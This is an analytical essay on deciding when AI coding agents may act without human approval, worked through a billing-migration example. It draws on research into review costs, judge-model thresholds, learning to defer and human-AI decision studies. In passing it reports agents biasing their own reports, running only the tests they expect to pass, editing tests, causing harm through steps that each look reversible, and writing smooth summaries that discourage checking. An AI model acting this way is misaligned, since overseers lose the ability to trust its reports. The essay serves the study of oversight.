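For the billing migration, level 3 gives more guidance than any of Feng and colleagues' roles. It requires a person to approve an agent's action unless the action is reversible or has another safeguard against harm. The agent could then merge code without approval, since an engineer can usually reverse a merge. Deleting the old service would require approval, or at least a tested backup.

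### What a metric may trigger

Neither framework specifies which signal should trigger the merge. Suppose one tracker merges the code when all 142 tests pass on a separate machine, and another merges it when the agent reports that it has finished. In both cases, the agent has the same capability, the merge is reversible, and the engineer has the same role. Both would fit level 3 in ExxonMobil's scheme, although the second relies on the agent's own report, which earlier research gives good reason to distrust.

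The levels describe how much freedom an agent has, whereas the question about a metric concerns a particular signal and a particular state change. A usable rule would have to name both, along with the conditions under which the signal counts. In the migration, the company might write:

- A failed test may start another round, up to a limit of 20.
- A full pass, on tests that the agent has not edited, and a "done" from the judge model may together mark the goal complete.
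- The engineer decides on the merge after seeing the test output and the changed files.
- No combination of signals may delete the old service.

The stages help draft these rules because they separate a result from the action someone might attach to it. But whether the second rule is safe depends on how often the tests and the judge model are wrong, and most of all on how often both are wrong at once.

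Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure this for a model that writes code and another that checks it. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of missing it both vary from task to task, then:

share of tasks with an undetected flaw = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss more mistakes on the tasks where the writer tends to make more of them. Suppose the agent introduces a serious flaw in 10% of migrations, and the judge model misses 20% of the flaws that engineers plant in code as a test. If the two models' errors were unrelated, 2% of migrations would pass with a serious flaw. But if the judge misses 60% of the flaws the agent introduces, perhaps because both models learned from similar code, 6% would pass. Ghanem would express this as a ratio of 3, where 1 means independent errors.

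The company's tracker would have the same level of automation in both cases, but three times as many flawed migrations would get past the judge. Ghanem's framework also has five autonomy levels, but it adds criteria a designer can apply to a single action: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, whether the company can verify the result, and whether somebody might try to fool the check.

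## Assigning authority by cost, error rate and reversibility

Levels and stages help a company set out its options, but they don't determine whether a particular state change is worth ten minutes of an engineer's time. Some supporters of the middle position would calculate this. For each state change, the company would estimate how often the signal is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how many mistakes a reviewer would catch. It would ask a person to review the change only if the harm prevented would outweigh the reviewer's time.

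### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose all 142 tests have passed and the judge model has returned "done". The company can close the goal automatically or have an engineer review the work first. Six quantities matter:

- *q* is the chance that "done" is right.
- *F* is the cost of a false completion.
- *h* is the cost of a review.
- *m* is the share of false completions that the reviewer misses.
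- *r* is the share of good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects.
- *D* is the cost of rejecting good work, mostly delay and an unnecessary round.

Closing automatically costs (1 − *q*)*F* on average. With a review, the company always pays *h*, still suffers the false completions that the reviewer misses, and sometimes delays good work. The average cost is then *h* + (1 − *q*)*mF* + *qrD*. Comparing the two, closing automatically is cheaper when:

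(1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)*F* < *h* + *qrD*

The left side is the harm a review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. For example, suppose *q* is 0.95, *h* is $20, *r* is 0.05 and *D* is $50.

| Cost of a false completion | Share the reviewer misses | Harm prevented | Cost of the review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 40% | $60 | $22 | Ask |
| $200 | 40% | $6 | $22 | Automate |
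| $2,000 | 90% | $10 | $22 | Automate |

A careless review of an expensive decision isn't worth its cost, even though the signal is no more reliable than before. But false completions would still cost this company an average of $100 per migration, so it has good reason to improve the review before abandoning it.

A better review usually takes longer. Suppose a half-hour review costs $60 and misses only 10% of false completions. At *F* = $2,000 it saves a net $28, less than the $38 that the ten-minute review saves. At *F* = $20,000 the half-hour review saves $838 and the ten-minute review $578. The cost of an error should therefore influence both whether the engineer reviews the work and how carefully.

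How accurate a signal must be before it can be used to close cases automatically depends on the costs involved. With the quick reviewer, automatic closing is cheaper only if the signal is right more than 98% of the time when *F* = $2,000, or more than 82% of the time when *F* = $200.

### How reversibility changes the answer

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists properties of a task that should affect how much freedom an agent gets. Three of them correspond closely to terms in the rule. Criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure, is *F*. Verifiability, the ease of checking the result, lowers *h* and probably *m*. Reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the effects, lowers *F*. The paper proposes letting software reassign a subtask automatically after a reversible failure, but requiring it to stop or call a person after a failure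 in an irreversible, highly critical task.

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if somebody notices it in time. If the company notices a share *v* of false completions early enough to reverse them at a cost of *U*, the average cost of a false completion falls to:

*vU* + (1 − *v*)*F*

Suppose reversing a bad merge costs $50, and a bad merge that nobody reverses costs $2,000. If engineers notice 90% of bad merges in time, a bad merge costs $245 on average. The quick review would then prevent only about $7 of harm, so the company should merge automatically. If engineers notice half, the average is $1,025 and the review prevents about $31 of harm, so the company should ask for the review. Merging automatically is the better choice when engineers notice more than about 64% of bad merges in time.

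An unrounded yen invoice might well go unnoticed until a customer complains. The company could then restore the old code, but it would already have sent the wrong invoices. A company that classifies merges as reversible because its code-hosting platform has a "revert" button would underestimate *F* for this kind of error.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the commands and requests that agents make, and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls overnight would need approval for about four. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the study examined each one in isolation. An agent could do permanent damage through a series of steps that each looked reversible, such as copying a database, redirecting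 the service to the copy and later deleting "unused" files.

### Separate thresholds for completing and sending back

A judge model could return a probability that the work is right instead of a plain "done". The company would then have three options at each check: complete the goal, send the work back for another round, or ask a person. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when each is best, assuming that the costly check is always right. In the notation above, if *w* is the probability that the work is right, the lowest expected cost is:

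min{(1 − *w*)*F*, *wD*, *h*}

The three terms are the costs of completing, sending back and asking. With *F* = $2,000, *D* = $50 and *h* = $20, the company should complete the goal automatically when *w* is above 0.99, send the work back automatically when *w* is below 0.4, and ask in between. The judge model can therefore start another round at 60% confidence that something is wrong, but it needs 99% confidence that nothing is wrong to close the goal. A false completion costs forty times as much as an unnecessary round, so using one threshold for both decisions would be wasteful or dangerous.

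Asking is best over a much narrower range if the reviewer makes mistakes. For the quick reviewer who misses 40% of false completions, the range is only about 0.97 to 0.98. At 0.95, where asking was better than completing automatically, another automatic round is better still. But that comparison makes the extra round look better than it is, because it ignores that the migration comes back after the round and someone or something eventually has to accept it.

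The thresholds make sense only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 90% of the work scoring 0.9 is right. A calibrated score can still be useless. If 90% of migrations are sound, a judge model that gives every migration 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but the company has to pay $20 to review each one. Another judge model, equally well calibrated, might give 0.995 to nine migrations in ten and 0.045 to the tenth. The company could act on its scores without any reviews, at an average cost of about $9 per migration. Kiyani and colleagues call the property that distinguishes the second model *sharpness*.

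They also provide a method that learns the two thresholds during use, without assuming that the score is calibrated. It sends every doubtful case to the resource-intensive check, along with a small random sample of the cases it would otherwise accept or reject. Without that sample, a system could wrongly accept nearly everything and its errors would go undetected. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step gave 44.2% accuracy with 5.32 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. The method reached 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while relying on the score alone gave 33.6%. The method reduced checking less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive.

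The method limits the average rate of each error over all cases. It could therefore meet its target and still have a high error rate on one kind of case, such as migrations that involve foreign currencies.

### When the adviser shades its report

These rules treat a score as an estimate of the truth, which the company can correct if it is miscalibrated. An agent's report on its own work may instead be consistently biased in one direction, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. Economists have studied whether a decision-maker should listen to a biased adviser or let the adviser decide.

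The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose a manager has to choose what share of customers to move to the new billing service this week. Only the adviser knows the right share, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager's loss is the squared difference between the chosen share and the right share. The adviser's loss has the same form, but the adviser prefers a share 0.1 above the right one.

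If the manager believed an exact figure, the adviser would add 0.1 to it. The manager would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add more. Exact figures therefore can't be credible. Crawford and Sobel show that the adviser can in effect report only which of several intervals the right share lies in, and that the advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer.

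With a bias of 0.1, the adviser's best option is to report "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The manager responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If the right share is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers the manager's response to "low" when the right share is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

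| Arrangement | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|
| No advice: the manager always chooses 0.5 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| Best possible advice: the manager chooses 0.15 or 0.65 | (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031 |
| Full delegation: the adviser always chooses 0.1 too high | 0.1² = 0.01 |

The manager's loss is three times as large when the adviser only advises as when the adviser decides. By keeping the decision, the manager avoids a small, steady bias but gives up most of the detail in the adviser's information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a manager should generally delegate as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to the manager's uncertainty. In this example, the adviser can't give useful advice once the bias reaches 0.25, but delegation still beats choosing without advice until the bias reaches about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. Beyond that,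 the manager does best to ignore the adviser and choose 0.5.

Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the manager worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a problem for a company that assumes requiring an engineer's sign-off can do little harm. An adviser who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever will be approved, so the veto can deprive the manager of information as well as prevent bad choices.

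The model leaves out several things that matter for the migration. Most importantly, the manager in the model cannot check anything, whereas an engineer can run last month's invoices through both services. A veto based on such evidence is much more useful than one based on suspicion. The manager in the model also knows the size of the bias, but nobody knows it for a coding agent, and it may vary from task to task.

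Closing a goal is also a yes-or-no decision. An engineer whose only evidence is the agent's recommendation can either follow it or ignore it, and following it gives the same result as letting the agent decide, but with a delay.

What an expert learns may also depend on whether the expert advises or decides. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision gathers information that serves the expert's own interests, while one who has to persuade someone else may do better to gather information useful to both, so advice can outperform delegation. Similarly, an agent that has to convince an engineer might run the invoice comparison, while one that can close the goal itself might run only the tests it expects to pass.

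Advice can also pass through intermediaries. Pinghan Liang models a minister who cannot communicate directly with the informed junior official, so a senior official controls what the minister learns. The senior official may also want a different outcome from the minister. An engineer who reads a judge model's summary of an agent's report is in a similar position, so the result for a single adviser may not apply.

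### Agents that ask for help selectively

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called *learning to defer*, in which a model handles the cases it is suited to and passes the others to an expert, who decides them instead. The work grew out of classifiers with a "reject option", which could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should defer, because the expert may find the same cases just as hard. Likewise, in the rule for reviews, the harm prevented depends on the reviewer's miss rate as well as the signal's error rate.

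Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply this idea to an agent that acts itself but can ask a person, a tool or a stronger model for help. They call it a *missed-support error* when the agent acts alone although help would have materially improved its output. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the share of useful help that the agent misses below a chosen limit, α. If the probabilities were known, the best policy would be to ask whenever the chance that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold.

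In practice the software has to learn the threshold as it goes:

1. The agent drafts an output, and the software gives the case a score from 0 to 1 for how likely help is to improve it.
2. If the score is at or above the current threshold, the agent asks for help. If it is below, the agent still asks with a small probability μ.
3. After each request, the software compares the outputs with and without help and records whether the help was useful.
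4. If help was useful in a case above the threshold, the software raises the threshold slightly. If it was useful in a case below the threshold, the software lowers the threshold much more, because each such case it finds by chance represents many that it didn't check.
5. The software can also use the result to improve the scores.

With α = 0.1, μ = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.001 after useful help above it and falls by 0.08 after useful help below it.

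Kiyani and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of tasks, however poor the scores are. If *N* is the number of cases in which help would have been useful, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

share missed ≤ α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(η*N*) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μ*N*)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μ*N*)

The extra terms shrink slowly. With the settings above and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees only that the agent misses at most about 30% of useful help after 10,000 cases in which help was useful, and about 12% after a million. For a company with 200 migrations a year, the formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee could be useful for individual tool calls, which are far more numerous. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their targets much sooner than this worst-case formula guarantees.

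Those experiments tested three older or smaller language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household robot plans and competition mathematics. The models were bad at deciding for themselves when to request help. Gemini 2.5 Flash requested help on 65% of the mathematics problems, although help would have corrected its answer only 4% of the time. On the diagnoses, Qwen 2.5 7B did not request help in 71% of the cases where help would have produced the right answer.

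For each model and task, the researchers set α to the share of useful help that the model missed when it decided for itself whether to ask, then compared how often each method asked. Scores learned from the task's text led to fewer requests in all twelve combinations. Scores based only on the model's stated confidence were unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than letting the model decide. A company therefore has a reason not to let an agent's confidence determine when an engineer sees its work.

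The help in these experiments came from extra patient data, a database tool, details of the robot's surroundings or a stronger model, not from people, who can get tired or rushed. The method also treats help that makes the result worse as if it made no difference. On the diagnoses, help corrected Qwen's answer in 10.6% of cases, but overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so help must have made a right answer wrong in about 11%. Limiting missed help therefore does not control the errors that a reviewer introduces, which the review rule accounts for through *r*.

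The method makes two other assumptions that matter for the migration. It assumes that the software learns promptly whether the help was useful, but a billing error may take months to surface. It also counts every missed case equally, so failing to ask about a report's layout is as bad as failing to ask before deleting customer records. A company could run the method separately for each type of state change, with a stricter limit on missed cases for the dangerous ones, but each version would then have fewer cases to learn from. For a deletion that nobody can reverse, always asking is simpler and safer than any limit above zero.

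### Estimating the numbers

These rules depend on numbers that a company must estimate, often from very few cases. Suppose 5 of its last 100 approved migrations were wrong. The company would estimate *q* at 0.95, but that record is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. At *F* = $2,000, the quick review would prevent about $20 of harm per migration at the low end of that range and $135 at the high end. The review costs $22, so a hundred migrations are too few to show whether it is worthwhile.

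The cost of a false completion is even harder to estimate if a few are much worse than the rest. Suppose 99 in 100 cost $200 and the remaining one costs $180,000. The average is about $2,000, so the company should ask. But after 20 false completions, there is an 82% chance that the company has not yet seen an expensive one. It would then estimate *F* at $200 and automate.

The reviewer's miss rate can also change. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If engineers missed as much, the quick review would be worth its cost only when a false completion cost more than about $3,300. The miss rate would also depend on how often the company asked for reviews, so adding reviews of low-stakes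 decisions could make reviewers miss more errors in high-stakes ones.

The other numbers can also change. The tests may become less accurate once an agent is working to pass them, and *F* grows as more customers move to the new service. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, proposes that teams record review times, error rates and false acceptance rates, and use them to raise or lower an agent's autonomy. It also treats a return to human work as a routine decision, because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more.

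Keeping such records gets harder once the company closes goals automatically, because the reviews that supplied the data stop. Random audits can replace some of those reviews, as in both methods that learn their thresholds. But if a company closes 200 goals a year, 5% of them wrongly, and audits a random 5%, it would examine about one false completion every two years, so it could take a very long time to notice that the error rate had doubled.

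## Do people who see a score decide better than the score alone?

Most research on formulas compared them with experts who worked without them, but an engineer reviewing the billing migration can see the test results and the judge model's verdict. In experiments, people who see an AI's advice often do worse than the AI alone, even though they could match it by always following its advice.

### People, AI and the two together

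*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well people performed with the system's help. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with an advisory signal.

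The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

People with AI did much better than people alone, by an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points. The second comparison is demanding because, when people and AI perform about equally well alone, luck helps determine which scores higher and becomes the standard.

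| Experiments | *g* against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for the migration. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

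A company could find out which group its engineers belong to by having them judge old migrations with the test results hidden. If they are less accurate than the tests, showing them the results will probably make their decisions more accurate, but still less accurate than the tests alone.

These experiments used AI systems that are now old, and few of them involved generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the new estimate gives no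 sign that better models have closed the gap. As models improve, there should be more tasks where the AI is better alone, and those are the tasks where involving people reduced performance the most.

Trials with doctors fit the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but the trial did not show that either group outperformed the AI alone.

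### Accepting a wrong answer

One explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias in 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

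The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues point out that this is more selective than blanket automation bias, since the physicians resisted most of the wrong advice. But the physicians probably still did worse than the AI would have alone. Judging from the reported figures, the AI was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians had rated the sources.

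An engineer could make the same mistake with a judge model that cites evidence. If the judge model returns "done" and links to a test called "rollback works", the engineer may stop worrying about the rollback script, even if the test only checks that the script exists.

Other experiments find less deference, or find that it depends on the effort involved. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed automation bias in about 7% of cases, and were generally reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checking suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. A company that requires a written explanation for rejecting a migration, but only a click for approving one, should expect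 its reviewers to be less likely to reject a bad migration.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the form of the advice also matters. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them, then counted how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. People who read a written explanation from the AI did this 16% of the time on visual puzzles and 48% of the time on logic questions from a law school admission test. The 16% partly reflects how hard the puzzles were, since people without AI solved only 25% of them. On the logic questions, people who read the explanations were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's 60%. A person can follow a written argument and find the faulty step, which is harder with a bare score. But each group had only 20 people, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

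### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give a score too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI program's predictions. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average.

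The radiologists did use the AI's predictions, which moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI ruled out a condition with high confidence and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked, since seeing patients' clinical histories improved their accuracy by 4%.

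Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The best-fitting rule was approximately:

log-odds of final opinion = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds of own opinion

Ideally, both weights would be 1, and the first term would include only what the AI added to the radiologist's own information. The weight of 0.26 means the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also wrongly treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

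Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist and the AI each put the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the AI used entirely separate evidence, the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or 94%. If it used only the shadow that the radiologist saw, the probability should stay at 80%. The estimated rule gives about 83% in both cases, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

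The same error is easy to make in the migration. The engineer sees that all 142 tests pass, and the judge model, given the same test output, returns "done". The engineer may take this verdict as a second confirmation, although it mostly reflects the same test results.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

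### When assistance helps, harms or loses to automation

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of double counting. Suppose the engineer must estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of invoices the new service will get wrong. The engineer has some information, *H*, and the AI provides a signal, *A*. The *loss* is the average squared error of the estimate.

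The value of a signal, *v*, is the amount by which it would reduce the loss if someone used it perfectly. What matters for an adviser is how much the signal adds to what the person already knows:

*v*(*A* given *H*) = *v*(*A* and *H* together) − *v*(*H*)

The value an AI's signal adds to what a person already knows can be much larger or smaller than the signal's value alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%, so two signals that are nearly useless alone can be valuable together. But a very accurate AI may add almost nothing to an expert's judgment if both have read the same X-ray.

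The benefit of giving a person the signal is then:

loss without the AI − loss with the AI = *v*(*A* given *H*) − cost of misusing the signal

Assistance does harm when the cost of misuse exceeds the value of the new information.

To calculate when this happens, Amin and colleagues assume that the evidence consists of many small, equally reliable clues. The person and the AI each average the clues they have seen. The *precision* of each average is one divided by the variance of its error, so it rises with the number of clues. The person's precision is τH, the AI's is τA, and the precision of what everyone knew at the start is τ₀. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the judge model relies on ten facts and the engineer knows six of them, λ is 0.6.

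| Who decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 1/(τ₀ + τH) |
| The AI alone | 1/(τ₀ + τA) |
| A person who treats the two as independent | 1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τH + τA |
| A person who combines them perfectly | 1/(τ₀ + τH + τN), where τN = (1 − λ)²/(1/τA − λ²/τH) |

τN is the precision of the new information in the AI's signal. In the third row, the second term is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

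For a person who double-counts, the best arrangement depends on the overlap and the AI's precision:

- If λ is below 0.5, the AI's signal always helps the person.
- If λ is above 0.5, the signal makes the person's decisions worse unless τA exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1). A weak AI mostly repeats what the person knows, and the person becomes too sure of it.
- The AI alone does better than the assisted person once τA exceeds (τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH)))/(4λ).
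- If λ is above ½ + τH/(2(τ₀ + τH)), the assisted person is never the best choice. The person should decide alone while more precise than the AI, and the AI should decide alone after that.

If τ₀ and τH are both 1 and the overlap is 0.6, the signal harms the person's decisions when its precision is below 0.4, and the AI does better alone when its precision is above about 1.21.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who combines perfectly |
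|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The AI would need a precision of about 3.1 to do better alone if the overlap were 0.2, but would only need to be more precise than the person if the overlap were 0.8.

The last column has the lowest loss in every row. A person who combined the signals perfectly would always decide better than the AI alone, because they would have all of the AI's information and some of their own. In this model, then, removing the person helps only because people misuse the signal. However, the model leaves out the time a person spends on review. When the AI's precision is 1.5, perfect review reduces the loss only from 0.400 to 0.397, which might not justify ten minutes of an engineer's time.

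A formula can capture some of this potential gain by combining the person's judgment with the score, so nobody has to be trained to reason perfectly. In the radiology data, a statistical combination of a radiologist's own reading and the AI's prediction was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI models make different errors. These results support the earlier suggestion of feeding an engineer's rating into a fixed rule, as long as the engineer gives the rating before seeing the judge model's verdict.

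Amin and colleagues predict that automation will eventually outperform people who see the AI's score, if AI improves and people keep double-counting. This assumes the AI can get enough of the evidence. In their model, a better AI draws more clues from the sources it can reach, which leaves the overlap about the same. If three employees know much of what matters about the billing service and haven't written it down, the AI may run out of clues before it reaches the threshold where automation does better.

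The thresholds also assume that people give the AI's signal full weight, but the radiologists gave it about a quarter of that. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, so a company can't yet look up the value for code review. It can still reduce the overlap by having the engineer examine things the tests and the judge model don't cover, such as customer complaints or a sample of last month's invoices.

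### Better ways to use the person

The poor average results may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether people had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback.

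When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, they did better with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone, by an estimated 0.30, although the data are also compatible with no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. No experiment in the set varied only feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the result. Still, people plausibly need to see an adviser's mistakes before they can predict them. Engineers reviewing migrations may wait months for a billing error to surface, so a company might have them practise on old migrations whose outcomes it already knows.

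Another common proposal is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the score. This should stop the score from shaping their first impression, and it gives the company a record of how well they do unaided. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and improved by 12 percentage points. Thirty-five of the radiologists also read each case before seeing the AI's prediction, but Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

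Committing first may also make people too attached to their own answer. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw the answer of an AI they knew was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50%, still well below the AI's. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. The more confident people were at first, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's answer. None of these studies directly compared people who committed first with similar people who saw the score from the start, so they can't show whether committing first helps overall.

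A third approach removes the need to decide when to trust the AI. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each turn, an AI rated every burning square, and the software blocked those rated too far below the best one. The player could then put out any one of the remaining burning squares.

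One setting controlled how far below the AI's top-rated square another square could score and still be available to the player. It ranged from allowing only the top-rated square to allowing any burning square. With the best setting in between, players did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. People usually make the result worse when the AI is far better than they are unaided, as it was here. The software seems to have prevented players' worst mistakes while letting them improve on the AI's first choice.

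The AI's rating decides which options the software removes, and the person chooses among the rest. This could suit a choice among eight plans for moving customers to the new billing service. It doesn't suit a choice between merging and not merging, where removing one option makes the decision. It also prevents an engineer from acting on something the AI doesn't know, such as a contract that makes the worst-rated plan the only legal one. The game was simple, and its players had no such private knowledge. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to real work.

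A company could also divide cases between the person and the AI. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and had otherwise used the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities and decided every case themselves. They calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule still needs a proper test. The result is consistent with the 2026 meta-analysis, in which combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task.

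### When oversight wears down the overseer

All these experiments measure people over hours or weeks, but an engineer who supervises agents for years may become a worse judge of their work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare cases that demand the most skill.

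In the migration, the engineer who remembers how the old service rounds yen invoices probably learned it by writing or repairing billing code. If agents do all such work for the next five years, the company may have nobody who would notice the error. A review would then add much less to the tests, even though the tests would be no better than before.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse than earlier software did, because the engineer has to keep approving requests while following a long series of plans, commands and results that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce smooth summaries that discourage checking.

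Their proposed remedies cover both the moment of decision and the years around it:

| Remedy | What the billing company might do |
|---|---|
| Commit first | Have the engineer record a view of the migration before seeing the verdict |
| Ask for reasons at important moments | Ask "What would change your mind?" before a deletion |
| Group related actions | Show one complete set of changes instead of 40 separate requests |
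| Plant known errors | Add a faulty change now and then to see whether the engineer catches it |
| Rotate and rest | Limit the length of review sessions and share them among several people |
| Practise without AI | Have engineers write some billing code themselves |
| Separate roles | Choose a reviewer who doesn't benefit if the migration finishes on time |

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the reviewer's miss rate, which determines whether a review is worth doing. But the measurement is rough. If the engineer misses 8 of 20, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The company also has to make the planted errors as hard to find as real ones, and remove any that get through.

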